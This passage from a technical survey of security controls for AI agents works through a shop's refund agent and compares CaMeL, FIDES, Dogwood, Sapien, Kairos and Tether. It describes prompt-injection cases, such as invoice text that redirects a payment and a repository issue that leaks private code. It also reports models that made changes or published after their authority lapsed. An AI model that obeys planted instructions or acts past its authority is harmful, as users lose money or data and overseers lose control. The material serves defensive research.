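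In one example, an agent has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email, and the invoice contains an instruction to change the payee to Mallory. Paying Mallory satisfies relative integrity, because the reference agent would have made the same payment if the invoice had simply named Mallory as the payee. Making a second, additional payment violates it. Similarly, the shop's diverted refund satisfies relative integrity if the plan takes the account from the ticket, but not if it takes the account from the order record. Under this definition, trusting the ticket is a fault in the plan, which the developer must fix.

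Dongol also applies both tests to known attacks. EchoLeak fails the test for leaks but passes the one for actions, because Copilot's answers could contain images anyway. An AgentDojo attack that hides a request for an extra payment to the attacker in a bill passes the test for leaks but fails the one for actions. A fence stops the extra payment but also stops the agent from paying the bill. Allowing payments to a list of the user's known billers lets the agent pay the bill, though an injection could still make it pay one of those billers twice.

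The proofs don't cover the shop's original agent, which has no fixed plan to give a reference agent because its model chooses each call after reading the ticket. They also exclude tools whose reply depends on the request, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. They cover simplified models of defences, not the code of CaMeL or FIDES.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

*AgentDyn* (2026), the benchmark that the ActGov researchers also used, shows a weakness of fixed plans. Its 60 tasks take 7.1 steps on average and involve about three applications each. All require the agent to plan as it goes. CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their utility on these tasks. Defences that filter out suspicious text also did badly, because they couldn't distinguish third parties' helpful instructions from malicious ones.

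Some of this loss is avoidable. A CaMeL program can contain branches, so the shop's program could refund one customer and send another a replacement, depending on the quarantined model's answer. An attacker may influence which branch runs but can't add a new one. This works when somebody can list the possible actions beforehand. That is realistic for a returns desk, where most tickets end in one of a few ways, but much less realistic for an agent that has to fix whatever a bug report describes.

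The *AgentDyn* and AgentDojo results for CaMeL are compatible because every *AgentDyn* task needs planning along the way, while Costa and colleagues count only 5% of AgentDojo's workspace tasks as needing it. A company could estimate its own loss from using CaMeL by counting its tasks with steps that nobody can specify until the agent has read something.

### Labels that spread

In the CaMeL example, the employee supplied the order number. If the agent had to find it in the ticket instead, the number would be untrusted. Under FIDES's rules, a tool's result inherits the labels of its arguments, so the order record and the account number in it would also be untrusted. The policy would block the refund even though the money was going to the right account.

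The label is partly justified here, because a false order number could make the agent refund a different order. The shop could declare that `look_up_order` always returns trusted data, but it would then also need to check that the order belongs to the customer who filed the ticket. The ticket system could supply the customer's identity from the login, which the attachment can't change.

Untrusted labels spread further when one label covers the whole conversation. In Microsoft's version of FIDES, one untrusted document makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes the document or hides it in a variable. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) acknowledges this and suggests labelling each message separately or letting labels expire when the agent condenses its history. Labelling each field of a tool's result also helps, because a support ticket's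 date and number can stay trusted even when the customer's message is untrusted.

### False content in a permitted action

An attacker can also do harm without changing which tools an agent calls. If an agent has to summarise three emails and post the summary on Slack, one of the emails can contain an instruction for the quarantined model to return an empty summary. The agent then makes the planned call to Slack but posts an empty summary. Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter policy that requires trusted arguments as well as a trusted call, but a summary of an outsider's email could not satisfy it.

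The problem is more serious when the quarantined model's answer controls access to something. Dongol models a support desk that releases order details only to a customer who supplies the right credential, and a quarantined model decides whether an email contains it. An attacker who doesn't know the credential writes that the desk has already verified them, and the model accepts this. The desk passes both earlier tests because an honest customer with the right credential would get the same reply. A stricter test, *relative robustness*, requires the reference agent to reproduce a leak and its actions in the same runs. The desk fails this test because the attacker's email works for every customer, which no single honest email would.

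The fix is to have the model extract the credential from the email and have ordinary code compare it with the record. Dongol proves that the desk then passes all three tests, whichever model it uses. The shop can do the same wherever a decision depends on a fact in its own database. But no database records whether a customer's coat is really faulty, so a customer who lies convincingly can still get a refund.

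### The work of labelling, and products that do it

Labels add to the rule-writing work described in the previous section, because someone has to decide how far to trust each data source and what data each tool may accept. The CaMeL paper lists writing and maintaining policies among the system's main limitations. Willison is enthusiastic about the design but "deeply nervous" about anything that requires ordinary users to think about security policies. There is less work when a developer sets the policies once for everyone. Costa and colleagues needed only three general policies for all of AgentDojo's tools.

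Microsoft has put FIDES into products that developers can try. In May 2026 it added an experimental version to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's documentation lists this version as available only in Python. GitHub's MCP server can attach labels to its results if the developer turns the feature on. GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent for the command line, has an experimental setting that enforces policies on some of that server's tools, but it doesn't yet cover other servers.

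The GitHub server labels files and issues from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This stops a known attack in which an issue in a public repository contains instructions for the agent to copy private code into a public comment. It offers less protection against text that an employee has pasted into a private repository from elsewhere, because that text would count as trusted.

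Forgotten labels are another risk. According to Microsoft's May announcement, a tool without a label counts as trusted and public, so a missing label would silently switch off part of the protection. In the current documentation, tool results are untrusted by default, so a missing label leads to refused calls instead. Developers should check which default their version uses.

When a call breaks a policy, Agent Framework can block it or ask a person to approve it. The prompt shows the tool and the label that caused the violation, which is more informative than the command alone, though Microsoft still considers these approvals coarse. Developers can also turn enforcement off, so that labels still spread but nothing is blocked. The shop could run in this mode for a few weeks to count how many legitimate refunds its policy would have blocked.

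## Checking sequences of actions and the moment they take effect

Suppose the shop's agent issues the correct $180 refund to the account on the order record, but the payment service is slow to reply. The harness reports a timeout and the model proposes the refund again, repeating this until it has made five requests. The payment service processed all five, so the customer has received $900. Every call was below the $200 limit and contained only values from trusted sources, so neither the Cedar rule nor a provenance label could distinguish the fifth refund from the first.

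A check can stop a second refund only if it has a record of the first. A *stateful* policy uses such a record, while a *stateless* one evaluates each request alone. Cedar is stateless, so it can't describe a sequence of actions, as InfoQ (2026) points out.

The shop also has to decide whether its record should count every attempted refund or only those the payment service has confirmed. If it counts only confirmed refunds, the count after the first timeout is still zero and the retry goes through. If it counts attempts, the retry fails, but so does a legitimate second attempt after an outage in which no money moved. For payments, counting attempts is safer because a missing refund is easier to fix than a duplicate one.

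### Temporal policies in Dogwood

In August 2026, AWS added *temporal policies*, which take earlier actions into account, to its AgentCore gateway. AWS's *Control agent behaviors and cost beyond a single action* gives examples of faulty sequences in which each request is acceptable by itself. An agent might look up a customer's account and then transfer money to a different account, or place a series of orders that each fall below the approval threshold.

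Customers write these policies in Dogwood, an open-source language that extends Cedar. According to AWS's *Temporal policies*, a Dogwood rule can require that a matching event happened within a certain time or that a condition has held since some event, and it can count events or add up their values. The shop could therefore stop the diverted refund with a rule like this one, which follows AWS's example for bank transfers:

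```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Shop__issue_refund",
  resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"shop-gateway"
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 1h AgentCore::Action::"Shop__look_up_order"::response{
    eventResource:  resource,
    input.order:    context.input.order,
    output.account: context.input.account
  }
};
```

The rule permits a refund only if a lookup of the same order in the past hour returned the same account. Without the line about the order number, any account the agent had looked up in that hour would pass, including another customer's. The shop would also have to remove its old Cedar rule, because a single matching `permit` rule is enough to allow a call. The shop could move the $200 limit into a `forbid` rule.

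Another `forbid` rule could limit the number of refunds. AWS points out that the count includes the current request, so a rule that forbids refunds once the count reaches one would block the first refund. The gateway records an action's response only when the action completes, so a rule that counted responses could miss the refund that timed out.

The larger problem for the shop is that the history covers only one session. The calling program chooses the session's identifier, and a new session starts a new count. If the harness crashed and a new run picked up the same ticket, the second refund would go through. A rule can use at most the last 24 hours of history, and adding or changing a temporal policy ends every open session. At the same time, AWS released rate limits that apply to each user across all agents and tools, but these cover periods of a second or a minute, so they would stop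 a runaway loop but not five refunds spread over an hour.

The shop can guard against duplicate refunds more simply by having its `issue_refund` function reject any refund that would bring the total above what the customer paid for the order, whichever session or employee makes the request. Temporal rules are more useful for limits that no single service can enforce. For example, the mail service can't enforce a ban on emailing outsiders after reading payroll data, because it has no record of what the agent has read.

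### Sapien's policy for each task

AWS's announcement includes no tests of how many mistakes or attacks such rules stop. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, did test a stateful system, which writes a new policy for each task. A model writes it from the user's request and the tools' documentation before the agent reads anything else, so text in an attachment can't influence it. The policy describes the permitted sequences of calls. For an employee who asks for a refund of order A-1042 to the original account, it might be:

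```
look_up_order(order="A-1042")@found
  . issue_refund(order="A-1042", account=PREDICATE(same_account))
  . send_email(to=PREDICATE(customer_address))
```

The dots mean "then", and `@found` saves the lookup result. Each predicate is a short Python function that compares an argument with the saved record.

Sapien turns this into an *automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them. In the first state, the agent may only look up the order. When the lookup returns, the automaton moves to a state that permits only a refund to the matching account. After the refund returns, it permits only the email. Sapien would then block a second refund and tell the agent why. But the automaton changes state only when a permitted call returns. If the refund call timed out and the harness did not report the timeout as a result, the automaton would presumably stay in the refund state and allow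 the retry.

Policies can also include alternatives, repetition and subtasks that the agent may do in any order. Sometimes a call could belong to more than one subtask. In one of the researchers' examples, the agent has to forward an invoice from Acme and answer a question from Bob, and both subtasks begin with an inbox search. Sapien treats the first search as possibly part of either subtask until a later call rules one out.

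Some tasks can't be specified until the agent has read something. If a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list, the first policy allows only fetching the list and leaves a hole for the rest. Sapien fills the hole by having the model write a further policy from the list's text, so anyone who can edit the list can influence that policy. Tiffany and colleagues accept this because the user chose to delegate to the list. In the shop, the same reasoning would be dangerous if a request to "settle this ticket" led Sapien to fill a hole from the ticket and its attachment.

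The researchers assumed that an attacker already controls the agent. For each combination of task and attacker's goal, they checked whether the policy permits any sequence of calls that achieves the goal. This is a much harsher test than the usual attack success rate, which also reflects the model's own resistance. They compared Sapien with a list of permitted tools that a model wrote for each task. Besides AgentDojo, they used Toolathlon, which has 108 longer tasks and more than 600 tools.

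| Benchmark | Attacks ruled out by Sapien | Attacks ruled out by a tool list | Tasks completed with Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 93.2–95.2% | 82.7–86.8% | 1 to 5 fewer of 97 than with no policy |
| Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.6% | 32.4% | Within 4% of the result with no policy |

Sapien did worse on Toolathlon because the researchers wrote attacks for that benchmark that use the same tools as the task. On each benchmark, over 80% of the attacks that remained possible depended on the meaning of some text. In one, the agent changes a candidate's rejection to a strong recommendation in a file it is supposed to write. The order of the calls and the file's name are correct, so rules about them can't detect the change.

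The main overhead is the time it takes to write the policy. The average Toolathlon task took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it. AgentDojo's tasks are much shorter, averaging 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien and 12 to 62 without, depending on the model. Ordinary checks took less than a millisecond each. On Toolathlon tasks that the agent completed both with and without Sapien, the policy reduced the number of model calls by about 20%, apparently because the agent could see from it what to do next.

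A refund ticket is closer in length to AgentDojo's tasks, so Sapien would add a lot to the time per ticket. But most of the shop's tickets are alike, and Tiffany and colleagues suggest reusing policy templates for similar tasks.

### Agenra's proofs about limited permissions

Once permissions can run out, changing them has side effects that are easy to miss. *Agenra* gives each permission a quota, and its core deducts from the quota before the tool runs. It does not restore the quota if the tool fails, so it would block the retry after the shop's first timeout. Dyad, an open-source app builder that the researchers studied, restores a user's quota when a message fails, which is reasonable for chat messages but would be risky for payments.

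The paper's main example involves deleting two files, but the same problem arises with the customer who has two open orders. Suppose the first permission allows one refund of the $810 order and the second allows one refund of the $180 order. The core always counts a refund against the first suitable permission with quota left. An administrator then widens the first permission to cover either order. If the agent refunds the $180 order first, it uses up the widened permission and can no longer refund the $810 order. It could, however, refund the $180 order again under the second permission. Although the administrator only widened a permission, the change can block a legitimate refund and allow a duplicate one.

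Agenra can certify that revised permissions still allow every sequence of calls that the old ones allowed. The researchers wrote 51 revisions, and Agenra certified all 21 that preserved existing work and none of the 30 that didn't. It also certified a real change in which Dyad raised a quota from five messages to ten. The certificate does not show that a revision is safe. In the researchers' report-sending application, raising the limit from one email to two passed the check because nothing stopped working, but it also allowed a second approved email.

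The proofs also show that no permission exceeds its quota, that each approval authorises at most one call, and that an argument comes from a particular tool if the policy requires it. They don't cover the Python code or the tools, which have to be trusted, and they assume that the core handles one call at a time. If a harness ran two refunds in parallel, both checks could read a count of zero before either refund changed it, which could allow a duplicate. Agenra uses a lock to prevent this, but a developer who wrote a simple counter might not. Agenra also can't check whether a trusted directory returned the right address.

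### Approvals that lapse before the action

An approval can also stop being valid before the agent acts on it. Suppose the supervisor approves the $450 refund for the coat, and the warehouse then reports that the returned parcel was empty. The supervisor withdraws the approval, but the agent has already prepared the refund. The call's arguments haven't changed, so their fingerprint still matches. If the harness doesn't check the approval again before running the call, the shop pays the refund.

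*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proposes *commit-time authorisation*, in which the service checks authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent. At that point, the approval must still be in force and cover this exact action, and the facts the approval depended on must still be true. Any earlier steps the action depends on must be complete, and the part of the workflow making the request must not have been cancelled.

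One approval has to meet all of these conditions. Suppose a supervisor approves a change to version 7 of a ticket. Somebody edits the ticket, which becomes version 8. The supervisor approves the change again for version 8 and then withdraws only that second approval. A careless check might ask whether an approval is in force, find the first one, and then ask whether an approval covers version 8, and find the second. Both answers are yes, but no approval in force covers the current ticket. If *J* is an approval with its supporting evidence and *s* is a condition, commit-time authorisation requires

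∃ *J* ∀ *s*: *J* meets *s*

whereas the careless check requires only ∀ *s* ∃ *J*: *J* meets *s*.

This mix-up of two approvals appears only in constructed tests, but simpler approval failures have affected real products. Santos-Grueiro found 17 security advisories, all for flaws since fixed, in OpenClaw, Cursor and Claude Code. In five, something changed after the approval, such as when a user approved running a script and somebody rewrote it before it ran. In the other twelve, the product did something the approval had not covered, such as running a command with arguments the user could not see. OpenClaw accounts for 13 of the 17, so the advisories don't show how common the problem is in other products.

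Santos-Grueiro then tested whether models notice a lapsed approval. The system prompt told them to make a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In some runs, the approval or one of its conditions lapsed partway through the task. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, received a notice, or could check the current status with a tool. The table shows how often the agent completed the task with an unauthorised change when the service itself made no check.

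| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |

The stronger models almost always stopped after a notice, but most models did not reliably check for changes on their own. GPT-5.6 Sol used the status tool after the change in 34 of 36 runs, and Sonnet 5.5 did so in only 12. Fable 5 has fewer runs because Anthropic's cyber safeguards blocked the rest.

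In many of the runs without a signal, the agent had no way to discover the change, so those results count less against the agents than they seem to. But in the 14 cases where the agent could have discovered the change with its ordinary tools, GPT-5.6 Sol still went ahead in 8 and Gemma in 13.

An agent's action can invalidate the approval for its next one. In a test with LangChain's approval feature, all five models put two approved changes to a ticket in one message. The first change created a new version of the ticket, which the approval for the second change did not cover, but LangChain made the second change anyway.

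When the service checked changes as they took effect, it let no unauthorised change through, but this was guaranteed because the scoring applied the same rule. More usefully, the service refused no legitimate changes in runs where the approval remained valid. In another test, a coding agent lost permission to publish to a live site. Without the check, GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Claude models published there anyway in all 12 runs. With the check, they never published to the live site, and in 11 of 12 runs they followed their instructions to publish to a staging site, for which they had separate permission.

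Benchmarks can hide this failure. On three tasks from τ-bench, an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark that Reddy and colleagues used, all five models made at least one change after losing authority. The official scorer still gave them full credit because it checks only the final database. Some of the utility that such benchmarks report could therefore come from unauthorised work.

The check added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds. It is harder to arrange when one service holds the approval and another makes the change, because the check and the change can't happen in a single indivisible step. Santos-Grueiro's solution is a *reservation*, a short-lived, single-use permission that the approval service issues for one exact action. If the supervisor withdraws the approval after the service issues a reservation, the refund can still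 go through until the reservation expires.

A shorter lifetime reduces that risk but causes some legitimate actions to fail. With 16 parallel workers changing different records, about 96% of actions finished when reservations lasted 0.1 seconds, and nearly all finished at 0.3 seconds. If the shop uses an outside payment provider, the provider would have to accept reservations. Otherwise the shop can only check the approval just before it sends the request, which leaves a small gap after the check.

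### Holding effects until there is more evidence

A monitor can also delay an action's effect. In an example from *Kairos*, Alice asks an agent to set up a code repository, and the agent follows a guide written by Eve. The guide leads it to install a script that runs whenever the agent commits code. Legitimate projects use such scripts too, so a monitor that must decide at once risks either blocking normal work or allowing an attack. Kairos holds the script in a staging area, where only the agent can use it. When the agent commits code, the script runs and tries to send Alice's private key to an outsider. Kairos refuses that request and discards the script.

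The agent runs in a small virtual machine, and all its effects, such as file changes and network requests, pass through Kairos. Kairos releases an effect immediately if the values that determine what it does, such as a recipient or a command, come from sources the operator trusts, and if the data is allowed to go to that destination. The operator can also set rules that forbid an effect. For all other effects, a second model decides whether to release them. It receives the user's task, the steps that led to the effect and the origin of each value. A person could make this decision instead.

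How long Kairos can hold an effect depends on the effect's type. It can easily hold file changes because it applies them to a copy. If a request changes something elsewhere and the agent only needs confirmation that it worked, Kairos can hold the request and give the agent a stand-in reply. It can't hold a request for information that the agent needs to continue, so the second model has to decide on that request immediately.

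| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Kairos | Utility, no defence | Utility, Kairos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 2.7% | 82.7% | 85.1% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 51.7% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o mini | 52.4% | 8.8% | 66.7% | 65.3% |

The utility figures are for tasks without an attack. AutoDojo is a version of AgentDojo in which the attacker rewrites each planted instruction over six rounds to get past the defence. The attacks that still worked on AutoDojo involved tasks in which the user tells the agent to follow a document, and the second model treated that request as permission.

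Most of the security came from the rules about where values originate. When Kairos refused every deferred effect on AgentDojo, attack success hardly changed, but the agent completed only 42.7% of tasks. Holding these effects and consulting a second model therefore restored task completion with little loss of security. Task completion recovered less on AgentDyn under attack, where the agent completed 37.1% of tasks with Kairos and 55.5% without it. Later steps often depended on an effect that Kairos was still holding, and completion fell most on tasks with two or more such delays.

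Kairos added about 2 milliseconds to each file operation and about 1 millisecond to each network request. Calls to the second model increased token use by 17.7% on ordinary tasks and by 33.6% under attack.

These security results don't test Kairos under the conditions of a real deployment, where it would see only file operations and network requests. The benchmarks simulate their tools in memory, so the researchers connected Kairos through an adapter that gave it each tool's name and arguments, which contain more information about what an action means. The tests also used old agent models. Kairos's check on where values come from would not stop the shop's repeated refunds, because the order number, amount and account come from the trusted order record every time.

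### Tether and what a shell command really does

Commands such as `python3 setup.py` show little of what they will do. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) therefore runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system and records its *system calls*, the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file or contact another computer. It translates these into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading, and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows the actions, Tether makes the file changes permanent; otherwise, it discards the copy.

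Tether also keeps labels on files, so it can treat the same command differently at different times. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless status report, copies a confidential list of servers over the report, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload. The copy gives the report the list's confidential label, so Tether blocks the second upload. Tether can follow data through any number of intermediate files.

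Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs of coding and system-administration agents from two benchmarks. They compared Tether with an open-source version of Claude Code's auto mode that used Claude Sonnet 5 as the reviewer.

| Monitor | Harmful runs blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Tether | 344 of 344 | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| Auto mode, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
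| Auto mode, given Tether's policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

The perfect score covers only attacks that Tether can model. The researchers left out runs with background processes or database queries, which Tether can block but not follow in detail. They also left out attacks that break no rule about files or networks, such as sabotaging code in a file the agent is allowed to edit. By their estimate, such attacks make up 28% of runs on one benchmark and 22% on the other, and no monitor of this kind could stop them.

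The false-alarm rate is probably too low as well, because the researchers refined the policy on benchmark runs until it stopped blocking too many harmless ones. They set the labels for each task without using the attackers' instructions, which makes the comparison fairer. In a separate test, an AI attacker initially got past Tether in 40% of cases. It no longer succeeded after the researchers fixed the gaps it had found, such as untracked hard links (second names for the same file).

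Some false alarms are hard to avoid. A search through every folder opens secret files, and Tether has to treat their contents as used even if the agent never uses them. Kairos compares values instead, so it avoids some of these alarms but can miss data that the agent has disguised. Tether's tracing tool, strace, slowed the experiments significantly, and Sistla and colleagues suggest replacing it with a faster one.

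### Costs of keeping records and holding effects

| System | Added delay | Records that must be right | Effects it can't hold or take back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien | 131 seconds per long task, mostly to write the policy | Position in the policy and saved results | Every permitted call runs at once |
| Commit-time authorisation | Under 1 millisecond on average | Approvals, versions and used reservations | Changes made with a reservation after somebody withdraws the approval |
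| Kairos | 1 to 2 milliseconds per operation, plus calls to a second model | Trusted values, staged files and held requests | Requests whose reply the agent needs |
| Tether | Significant slowdown from tracing | Labels on files and on the agent's context | Network requests it has already forwarded |

Accurate records matter more for refunds than a few milliseconds of delay. If the harness crashes after the payment service accepts a refund but before the harness saves the new count, the next run will issue the refund again. Agenra avoids this by counting the refund against the quota before issuing it. Santos-Grueiro's design marks the reservation as used in the same database transaction as the change, so either both are saved or neither is. Keeping the count in the agent's conversation provides neither protection, and the model may lose the count when the harness shortens the history.

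Holding an effect is worthwhile only if something that happens meanwhile could change the decision. Running Eve's script revealed what it was for. The shop can usefully hold the customer's confirmation email until the payment service reports success, because that report shows whether the email is true. But if the refund is going to a stranger's account, the agent's later actions are unlikely to reveal the mistake, so holding the payment would help only if a person used the time to check the account.
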